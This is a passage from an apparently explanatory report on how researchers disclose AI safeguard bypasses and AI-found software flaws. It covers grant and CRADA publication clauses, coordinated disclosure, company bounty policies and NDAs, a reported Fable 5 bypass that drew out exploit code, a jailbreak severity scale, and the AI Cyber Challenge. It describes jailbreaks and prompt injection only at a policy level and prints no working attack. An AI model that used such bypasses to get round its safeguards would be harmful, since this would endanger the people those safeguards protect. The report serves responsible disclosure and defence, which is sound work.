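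The two sides share all the data they produce, and each may use it for its own purposes within the terms of the agreement. So if officials stopped the government's side from publishing, as they reportedly did with CAISI's model assessments in June 2026, a university working under the 2018 template could still send its own manuscript to NIST, wait 30 days and publish, even in the middle of a joint project. NIST could end the agreement on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the signatories failed to settle a dispute, but no clause in the template would let it recall the paper.

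The template is eight years old, so a university negotiating now should work from NIST's *Sample CRADA* (2026), posted in August, and check whether the publication clause has changed. The parties can also agree on exceptions in an appendix. NIST's announcement of CAISI's agreement with OpenMined did not include the publication terms.

Terms for groups of partners vary more. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, has a template for its own consortia, in which companies combine their products to demonstrate a defence. The parties agree not to exchange proprietary information, and they dedicate their joint intellectual property to the public domain. The article headed "Proprietary Information and Publication" contains no rule on reviewing papers. Members also give up copyright in what they write for the project, which could be a problem if a journal wanted copyright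 transferred to it. They may not share export-controlled technical data with foreign nationals, including their own employees, without first obtaining any licence or approval the law requires. University laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so this rule could restrict a paper's authors well before they submitted it.

The NIST AI Consortium is stricter about public statements. Members may describe the consortium using a paragraph NIST wrote for them, and NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against those who say more. They may repost official news about its AI work only if the news originally came from NIST. Anyone planning an "external piece, such as an Op-Ed" must send the draft to NIST's staff, who have the public affairs office review and clear it.

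NIST does not say whether a research paper counts as an external piece. A paper about a jailbreak isn't obviously a statement about the consortium, but its introduction might well describe the consortium's work, and its acknowledgements might thank other members. The consortium's full contract presumably settles this, but applicants see it only late in the process. NIST will not treat anything in an applicant's first letter as proprietary, so the letter is a poor place to mention an unrepaired flaw.

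### The team's flaw under each agreement

Suppose the invented student's university holds an Alignment Project grant on the sample terms. If the student made the discovery herself, using the public chatbot and the open-weight model, the university can probably report it to the companies on the first day and submit a paper on day 42, the conference deadline. It needs no approval for either.

If she made the discovery with her two colleagues at the institute, the university should obtain the department's written consent before it writes to the companies. The confidentiality clause covers private disclosure as well as publication, and a company that sells a chatbot is not directly involved in the funded project. The institute would have little reason to refuse, but the template sets no deadline for a reply, and a ten-day wait would take almost a quarter of the team's time.

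The first company lent the unreleased model to the institute, so publishing results from it depends as much on the institute's promises to the company as on the university's grant. The template does not mention models lent by third parties. The safest paper for day 42 would leave out that company's results, although this would weaken the claim that the technique works on several kinds of model.

The template does not require the team to wait for the companies to finish their repairs. Publishing a preprint on the second day would be reckless, but its timing alone would not breach the grant agreement. If criminals then used the technique and newspapers blamed the institute, the department might invoke the rule on disrepute. The team would be bound by any embargo it agreed with the companies, even though the grant does not require one. If the embargo delayed the project, the university would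 have to tell the department.

The team would have to publish its useful findings eventually if it had a Systemic AI Safety Grant. It could reasonably wait 90 days for vulnerabilities to be fixed, but it should ask UKRI in writing before deciding never to release its attack code. If it used Isambard-AI, it would also have a similar duty to share results, whoever paid the student's salary. The team could therefore need one public body's consent to disclose a joint finding while having agreed with another to try to publish it. Because the two duties come from separate contracts, the team would have to raise the conflict with both bodies.

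Under NIST's 2018 template, the manuscript would have to reach NIST by day 12. The team could write to the second and third companies sooner, because a private report is not a public disclosure, as long as neither side treated the technique as a secret invention. If the first company had lent NIST its unreleased model as proprietary information, NIST could not show the student the results without that company's written consent. The dispute would then begin in the laboratory, long before there was a draft to review. Membership of the AI Consortium would also require the student to get clearance for a newspaper article, and it might be wise to ask about the paper at the same time.

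A contract shows only what each side may do. Finding out how the rules work in practice would require asking grant holders and officials about the drafts they exchanged, the requests they made and the papers they delayed. A grant manager might ask a team to wait a month without mentioning any clause, and the team might agree because the request was sensible or because it hoped for another grant. It is also possible that no official has ever used the disrepute rule against a researcher.

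Universities can remove some of the uncertainty before they sign. In the Alignment Project's template, the covering letter takes precedence over the standard terms, and DSIT has used it to change the notice period. A few more sentences in that letter could give the university the right to publish joint findings, set a ten-day limit for consent to private reports, and exclude good-faith research from the rule on disrepute.

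## How are flaws in AI models reported before a paper appears?

Once a university's partners agree that it may write to the companies, it needs a contact and a date after which it may publish. Software security has a procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled reports since 1988, and most proposals for AI models start from its methods.

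### From report to publication

The researcher first reports the flaw privately, normally to the company that makes the product. She states which product and version she tested, what an attacker could do and how to reproduce the result. If she can't reach the company, or if several companies' products have the flaw, she can ask CERT/CC to make contact for her.

The company's engineers then validate the report by repeating the attack, and decide how serious the flaw is. The company and the researcher agree on an embargo, which traditionally lasted a few months, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The researcher could still warn other affected organisations privately during the embargo. Meanwhile, the company writes a fix and distributes it to its customers. Finally, the researcher publishes, and CERT/CC issues an advisory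 so that users know what to install.

The arrangement works because the date is fixed. The company gets time to repair the flaw but cannot suppress the finding by doing nothing, and a researcher who knows she may publish in three months has less reason to publish immediately.

### Where the procedure fits AI models badly

Correcting a faulty line of code can usually fix a software flaw permanently. A model's behaviour, however, comes from its training, so a company normally responds to a bypass by retraining the model or adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Either can make the attack fail more often without stopping it altogether. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Computer Weekly reported that UK AISI bypassed every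 system it tested, although the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, had grown from minutes to several hours.

The safeguards on AI models are getting better, but it isn't obvious when a flaw in them counts as fixed. The researcher and the company have to agree on how often an attack must fail before they consider the flaw fixed.

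Reproducing the flaw is also harder. A model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next, and its developer may have changed it in between. OpenAI's public safety bounty, a programme that pays for reports, accepts a method of hijacking an AI agent only if it works at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This threshold keeps the company from investigating flukes, but an attacker can keep trying a less reliable method. An attack that works one time in five has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

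A single method of bypassing a model's safeguards may work on models from several companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to their competitors, so the person who finds a shared flaw generally has to tell each company herself. She must also set one disclosure date for all of them, because if one company announces its repair before the others are ready, attackers may try the same method on the models that are still vulnerable.

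Flaws in open-weight models are the hardest to handle before publication, because old copies of the models stay in use. The developer can warn the users it knows about, but nobody has a complete list of users, and a warning that reaches thousands of unknown users practically makes the flaw public. An embargo with a fixed end date can still help if it gives the larger operators time to add their own filters.

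It is not obvious which problems warrant advance notice. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reserves it mainly for what it calls security vulnerabilities. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, these must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious users meaningful help towards near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce includes a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, and puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. The requirement for a fix is a poor fit for open-weight models, where an unfixable flaw may be the most dangerous kind. Still, a university laboratory could benefit from writing a similar policy before it finds any flaws. The AI Evaluator Forum already requires one from evaluators who follow its AEF-1 standard.

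### The British proposals of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far cyber security methods could be adapted to AI safeguards. They proposed principles for two kinds of programme, which Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* calls Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. A bounty programme offers rewards, while a disclosure programme gives people a way to report bypasses. The two bodies started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws and also drew on UK AISI's experience as a partner and judge in the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents.

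They advise companies to define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as a success. A company should also review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them. This would help when a model answers differently from one day to the next, because the company could examine the researcher's exact exchange instead of a summary.

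Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of UK AISI also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They wanted companies to have good basic security before opening a reporting programme, and cautioned that such a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

The proposals leave the harder questions for future research: how a company should judge the severity of a bypass when it does not know where its customers use the model, how companies should cooperate on attacks that transfer between their models, and how public the programmes should be. A researcher with a paper to publish needs an answer to the last question more than anyone, so the proposals are more useful to a company setting up a programme than to the hypothetical student.

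### What companies accept

The best evidence on companies' policies comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The three University of Edinburgh researchers took 264 AI companies from product lists published by the research firm Gartner. They searched bug bounty platforms, websites and standard security files for each company's disclosure policy, then coded the passages about AI. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.816). The team also used archived pages to trace how the policies changed up to August 2025.

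The study found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bounty programmes, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% offered only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that build models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
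|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are based on small numbers. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaking, so one more acceptance would have raised the rate to 36%. Still, it makes sense that companies accept reports of flaws that threaten their property or their customers' data much more readily than reports of flaws that make a model say something it shouldn't.

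Eight companies excluded AI flaws with no demonstrable impact, seven regarded some reported "attacks" as expected behaviour, and five mentioned poor reproducibility. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first argument is reasonable if the aim is to protect customers from one another, but it fails when a user wants instructions for hurting people who don't use the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply to the second argument that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

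Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents and the academic literature. Companies tended to clarify their rules on AI flaws only after researchers had written about the flaws and incidents had occurred. Some academics will therefore have published attacks when there was no suitable channel for reporting them. The study covers companies' written policies, not how they handled reports, and it predates the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic opened in 2026.

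### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to spare researchers from filling in a separate form for every company. Longpre and colleagues, who include academics and staff of Google, Hugging Face and CERT/CC's parent organisation, compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some of the security researchers also tried early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found.

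The 12 systems had little in common. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, eight involved some coordination with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for other details a developer needs, such as the version, the reporter's location and whether the reporter used the company's website, its programming interface or another firm's product. Only Google's and CERT/CC's forms included a question about whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients of reports called this essential for deciding what to handle first.

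FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the third stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

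The software then produces a report that both people and computers can read. The reporter can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI suggests organisations that seem relevant to the affected model. By default it does not store the report, so it does not build a central collection of working attacks.

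FLARE-AI could save days when a team reports a bypass that works on three companies' models. The team would have to check the suggested recipients, since some incident databases publish what they receive. FLARE-AI cannot make a company reply or accept an embargo. It can send reports to CERT/CC, which is better placed to negotiate a common disclosure date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave date the release to July 2026 and describe the project as early-stage. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

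### Non-disclosure agreements and the case for secrecy

Accepting a bounty for a jailbreak can prevent a researcher from publishing a paper about it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be admitted to a bounty programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade the result by criteria the researcher could not see.

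The secrecy these NDAs require has no end date. Anthropic's terms forbade participants to discuss bypasses outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's agreement covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Neither clearly allowed a participant to warn another company whose model had the same flaw. Researchers need the company's permission to publish even after the flaw is fixed, whereas the earlier arrangement let them publish in exchange for a few months of silence.

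OpenAI's public safety bounty, opened in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms and invites researchers to apply. To qualify for the public bounty, a flaw must also have clear recommended steps for fixing it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI says it aims to pay for specific bug fixes, not general improvements to its products.

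Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes entirely, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak, attaching redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

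The two authors are not neutral, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They suspect that companies keep quiet partly because a record of known risks could help someone sue them. The evidence for this is indirect, and they admit that SpaceXAI's silence might equally be due to an overstretched or disorganised safety team.

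Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, even after fixing a flaw. A small variation on the bypass may get past the new filter or work on a competitor's model. A full record of the exchange can be dangerous by itself if it includes the model's correct answer to a question about a pathogen. These reasons justify withholding working prompts and harmful answers for a long time, perhaps permanently, but not stopping the researcher from warning another affected company or from announcing a year later that the flaw existed.

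Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a non-disclosure agreement that would protect full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers before then. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports year-round, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at the same time, and support finders in publishing under their own names once the embargo ended.

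A clearinghouse would help most with flaws that several models share, but Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting flaw information in one place could attract attackers. The clearinghouse might also lack independence, because the participating companies would fund the bounties.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A bypass can have consequences long before anyone writes a paper about it. Three days after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, the American government issued an export control order against Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

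The US government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Bove also reported the controls and the model's return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

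Researchers at Amazon found the bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic confirmed that their report had prompted the order. It said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried had reproduced the exploit.

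How the finding reached the government is less clear. According to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that an unnamed party had shared it with officials, who gave the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter against the controls, The Record reported. The public account of the order's reasons comes mainly from Anthropic, the company it affected, so officials may have had other grounds for it.

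Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

The repair was fast, taking less than three weeks. But coordinated disclosure is meant to keep a flaw quiet until the company has fixed it, and the sudden withdrawal of a famous model alerted attackers that there was something to look for. The episode could also make researchers and companies more careful about what they tell officials. A university team that reports a fairly minor bypass to a government partner might not expect the product to be withdrawn for everyone, including other academics who are studying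 it.

### An open channel and a scale of severity

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The Record called it a bug bounty, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as unpaid. Its terms are much closer to the CERT/CC tradition. Anyone can submit without an NDA, and researchers may tell other affected companies and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. These terms are probably worth more to an academic than a reward. But they apply only to cyber jailbreaks, so a biological jailbreak of the same model would still come under the stricter rules.

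Anthropic also published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreaks, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to its most capable cyber models. It takes after the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) gives five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). There are four criteria:

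- How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker can already do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of task does it unlock?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can others discover it?

Under the first criterion, the rating depends on the date. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw before it was public would have given attackers a great advantage. Ordinary scanners can find it today, so the same behaviour would now add nothing.

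This is a sensible way to separate alarming demonstrations from new dangers. It also suits Anthropic, because if its account of the Amazon report is right, the bypass over which it lost 18 days of sales would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic has asked academics, industry, civil society and governments for comments. Universities could press for an outside body to do the grading, since a shared scale is of little use if each company grades its own products in private.

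### Legal safe harbour

Testing for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for things that its terms of use forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or, in a bad case, threaten legal action. A safe harbour is a promise not to take such action if the researcher acts in good faith and follows certain rules. To be of much use to a university, it should cover both legal action and account closures, because a laboratory that loses access halfway through a study cannot check whether a repair works.

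Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that excludes jailbreaks from its programme may also exclude them from this protection. A company can also waive only its own claims and cannot promise that a prosecutor or another company won't take action, which is why many researchers want protection in law.

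Disclose.io, a group that campaigns for security researchers, examined ten American state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbour for security research done with AI in any of them. The bills regulate developers rather than researchers, but the group worries that they could discourage research indirectly. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might block legitimate security work along with the attacks.

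A statute protecting good-faith researchers would still need limits. Longpre and colleagues support such protection, but note that some evidence, above all child sexual abuse material, may be illegal to hold whatever the researcher's purpose. It would also be hard to defend protecting someone who published a working way around a model's weapons safeguards on the day she found it. Requiring private notice and a reasonable embargo would deal with most such cases.

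### A timeline for the invented team

Suppose the student and her two colleagues at the British institute find their bypass on Monday 11 January 2027, six weeks before the conference deadline. None of them has signed a bounty NDA. The following schedule might work.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | The team records the model versions, dates and success rates, and restricts access to the working inputs. |
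| 14 January | 3 | With the institute's consent, it writes to all three companies and CERT/CC, proposing to publish on 14 April. |
| 28 January | 17 | Two companies have reproduced the bypass. The open-weight developer has not replied, so CERT/CC tries another contact. |
| 8 February | 28 | The chatbot company adds a classifier. The team tests again and finds that success has dropped from 70% to 2%. |
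| 15 February | 35 | The companies and the institute receive the manuscript and have a week to comment. |
| 22 February | 42 | The team submits a version without the working inputs and does not post a preprint. |
| 31 March | 79 | The open-weight developer releases a retrained version and advises users of old copies to add a filter. |
| 14 April | 93 | The 90-day embargo ends. The team posts a preprint, and CERT/CC publishes an advisory. |

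Most of the disclosure happens in the letter of 14 January, which should give each company the evidence about its own model and tell it that other companies are affected. The team must not reveal to the other two companies that the first company's unreleased model exists. The institute's researchers should write to the first company themselves, because it lent them the model. The letter should also ask permission to submit the paper confidentially to a conference. Without that permission, the team might have a finished paper on 22 February that it has promised not to show to anyone. If only the first company refuses, the team can leave that company's model out of the paper.

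With 2% of attempts still succeeding on 8 February, the chatbot company may want to call the flaw fixed and announce this at once. That could expose the open-weight model seven weeks before its new version is ready, so the team should ask the company to wait. The team should also refuse to extend the date past April just because some attempts still succeed, since that may be true of every model for years.

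The schedule could break down if another group publishes the same bypass on, say, 9 February. Staying silent would not protect anyone from the part that is now public, and the student might lose credit for her discovery. The January letter could also allow the team, after giving the companies 48 hours' notice, to confirm what the other group has published and post a short account of its own work. The team would still withhold the working inputs and any results that the other group did not have.

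## How are software flaws found by AI systems reported?

Governments and universities also use AI models to find flaws in ordinary software, such as browsers, operating systems and medical databases. These flaws suit coordinated disclosure much better than jailbreaks, because somebody can usually write a patch to fix them. Much of the public work concerns open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

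AI systems can produce reports faster than people can check them. A model can search a large program overnight, but a person has to decide whether each finding is real and how serious it is. This can take hours or days per report, according to *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed them, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video program, complained that Google sent them valid reports without patches.

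The reports have since improved. In March 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that he and other maintainers were now receiving AI-generated reports of real flaws. This is better for security but doesn't necessarily save the maintainers time, because they have to patch a real flaw as well as check the report.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The American defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Teams built systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. The winner, Team Atlanta, brought together Georgia Tech, two South Korean universities and Samsung Research.

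For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of 24 open-source projects. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems worked on their own for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial AI models. A system could earn up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed and up to six for a patch, because a patch saves developers more work. It could gain up to seven more points for correctly matching its findings, such as a flaw with its patch, or lose up to seven for a wrong match. Inaccurate submissions also reduced its score.

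The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, but Team Atlanta's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), still gives 70. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

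A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, so maintainers still have to read AI-written patches before they accept them. Zhang and colleagues, who include competitors in the contest and staff of its organiser, Kudu Dynamics, gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI patching tools and had experts read the results. Of the patches that passed the automatic tests, the experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other tool's 57. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches were still incorrect. One faulty patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

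### From the contest to the maintainers

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18, for which the teams had provided 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27. The total probably rose because checking continued after the final, though the three counts may also treat duplicates differently.

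Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which helped report these flaws. OSTIF chose a security company, Ada Logics, to reproduce every finding before anyone contacted a maintainer. The organisers and their partners then privately sent the maintainers proof of the flaw, advice on repairing it and, in several cases, a patch from one of the competing systems. They agreed to keep the details secret until the maintainers released a fix or 90 days had passed.

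This spared the maintainers from false alarms, but some of the 27 findings were still of little use to them, either because developers had already fixed the bug or because the project didn't consider it a security problem. For example, the developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they don't treat such an error as a security flaw.

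Some projects fixed their bugs before the reports arrived, probably because the research teams had already sent them the small test programs used in the search. Running those programs turned up the same bugs. This did no harm, since the maintainers were the right people to find them, but it shows that a research team can reveal a flaw without describing it, by releasing the tool that finds it.

The organisers had less trouble with the research paper. Its results were about the seven systems, so Zhang and colleagues could analyse all of them closely and leave out the details of the real flaws. Researchers writing about a single jailbreak cannot separate the result from the flaw so easily.

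DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day DARPA announced the results, and the other three did so later. More than half a year later, Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the winning system, found all seven largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The systems depended on the contest's cloud computing, which the organisers had shut down, and the winning system alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues built a framework called OSS-CRS to run such systems without the contest's cloud, and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, adopted the framework in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*.

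DARPA has been slower to release the contest's data. In August 2025 it promised to do so within weeks, but Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for the official release when they wrote their 2026 paper. Other academics need that data to check the paper's results.

### Britain's test on its own code

The British government tried a similar search on its own published code. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly hackathons for a month, with specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC. Staff from nine government organisations used leading AI models to scan the code. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, according to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. That is about £32 a finding, less than the cost of an engineer spending half a day checking one.

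Some of the flaws were serious, including one that could have let an outsider run code on a machine that supported a key government digital service. The government repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place. The government did not publish a breakdown.

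In the government's pilot, the main bottleneck came after discovery. The models produced possible flaws far faster than people could validate them, and confirmed flaws then had to go through each department's normal repair process. One team tried to reduce the load by passing the code through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's findings. In one case the system lowered a finding's severity after detecting a backup mechanism. A team member still checked every line. The government concluded that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used. This is plausible, but each team built its own tools, so the pilot was not a controlled comparison.

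The departments did not have to negotiate an embargo because the government owned the code and could repair it. The next phase will include private code, and sending it to an outside AI company creates new confidentiality risks, as the NCSC warns in guidance summarised in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. A university that joins this phase should expect stricter limits on what it can publish.

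### Consent, deadlines and credit

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets rules for reporting flaws that the company finds in other people's software. OpenAI reports flaws privately by default. It usually publishes a flaw only with the explicit consent of the vendor or maintainer, and it does not commit to a strict timetable.

The policy's broad exceptions let OpenAI publish without consent if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, if the maintainer is unreachable or has not acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI's own rights or property. OpenAI may also change the policy or depart from it, so it offers maintainers cooperation but no firm promise of secrecy or publication.

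Anthropic relies more on deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently allows 90 days before publication. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high in severity, and after 45 days otherwise. It will publish sooner if a patch comes out first, but will generally wait another 30 days before giving full technical details. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

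Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws. But they also give maintainers a third as much time to repair the most serious flaws, while the number of reports is growing. Anthropic has not always published on time. Nearly three weeks after it opened a public record of its reports, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline and were still secret.

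University teams can be less formal about reporting flaws. FuzzingBrain, an academic team that came fourth in the AI Cyber Challenge, went on to search other open-source software and had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects by February 2026. The team says maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. It sends some reports through GitHub issues, which anyone can normally read on an open-source project, whereas OpenAI avoids public trackers by default.

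| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FuzzingBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to publish | Usually required, with broad exceptions | Not required after the deadline | No stated rule |
| Deadline | None fixed | 90 days now; 30 or 45 days from January 2027; 7 days if attackers are using the flaw | None stated |
| Credit | "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", sometimes with named people or systems | No rule in the policy | No stated rule |
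| Check before reporting | A security engineer | Generally a human researcher | The team's own four-part check |

Neither company's policy settles how to credit a university partner, so academics who search for flaws with a company should agree on credit beforehand, and should also ask whom they may tell about their findings. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the terms of its Mythos programme in May 2026 to let partners share their findings with maintainers, regulators, the media and the public, subject to normal disclosure practice.

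Anthropic's public record uses a method that could help academics protect their claim to a discovery during an embargo. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters computed from a full description of the flaw. Nobody can practically reconstruct the description from the hash, but changing a single letter of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is the same (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). A student who published a hash of her own finding could later prove that she had the description by that date, though not that she was the first to find the flaw.

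### Reports and repairs in 2026

Anthropic's record also describes the backlog in unusual detail. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, as real, according to Anthropic (2026). The confirmed flaws include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629, about 12% of those reported. Some of the remaining reports are recent, so that share should rise. Anthropic says human review is what limits how many flaws it can report. It has also held back many confirmed bugs because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

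Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside firms' check and may include false alarms. Some maintainers prefer to receive unchecked reports. According to Anthropic, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the Firefox browser while the company's researchers were validating their first Firefox flaw, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, encouraged them to submit everything in bulk. Mozilla has paid engineers, though, and a project with two volunteers could hardly accept reports that way.

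These totals cannot be used to calculate how fast reports are arriving. In November Anthropic removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so its count of reported flaws was lower than in October.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose two volunteers maintain a project and each has ten hours a week to check reports. If a report takes four hours, near the low end of CNCF's range, together they can check five a week. Suppose also that 12 reports arrive every week, the volunteers start with no backlog, and they read the reports in order.

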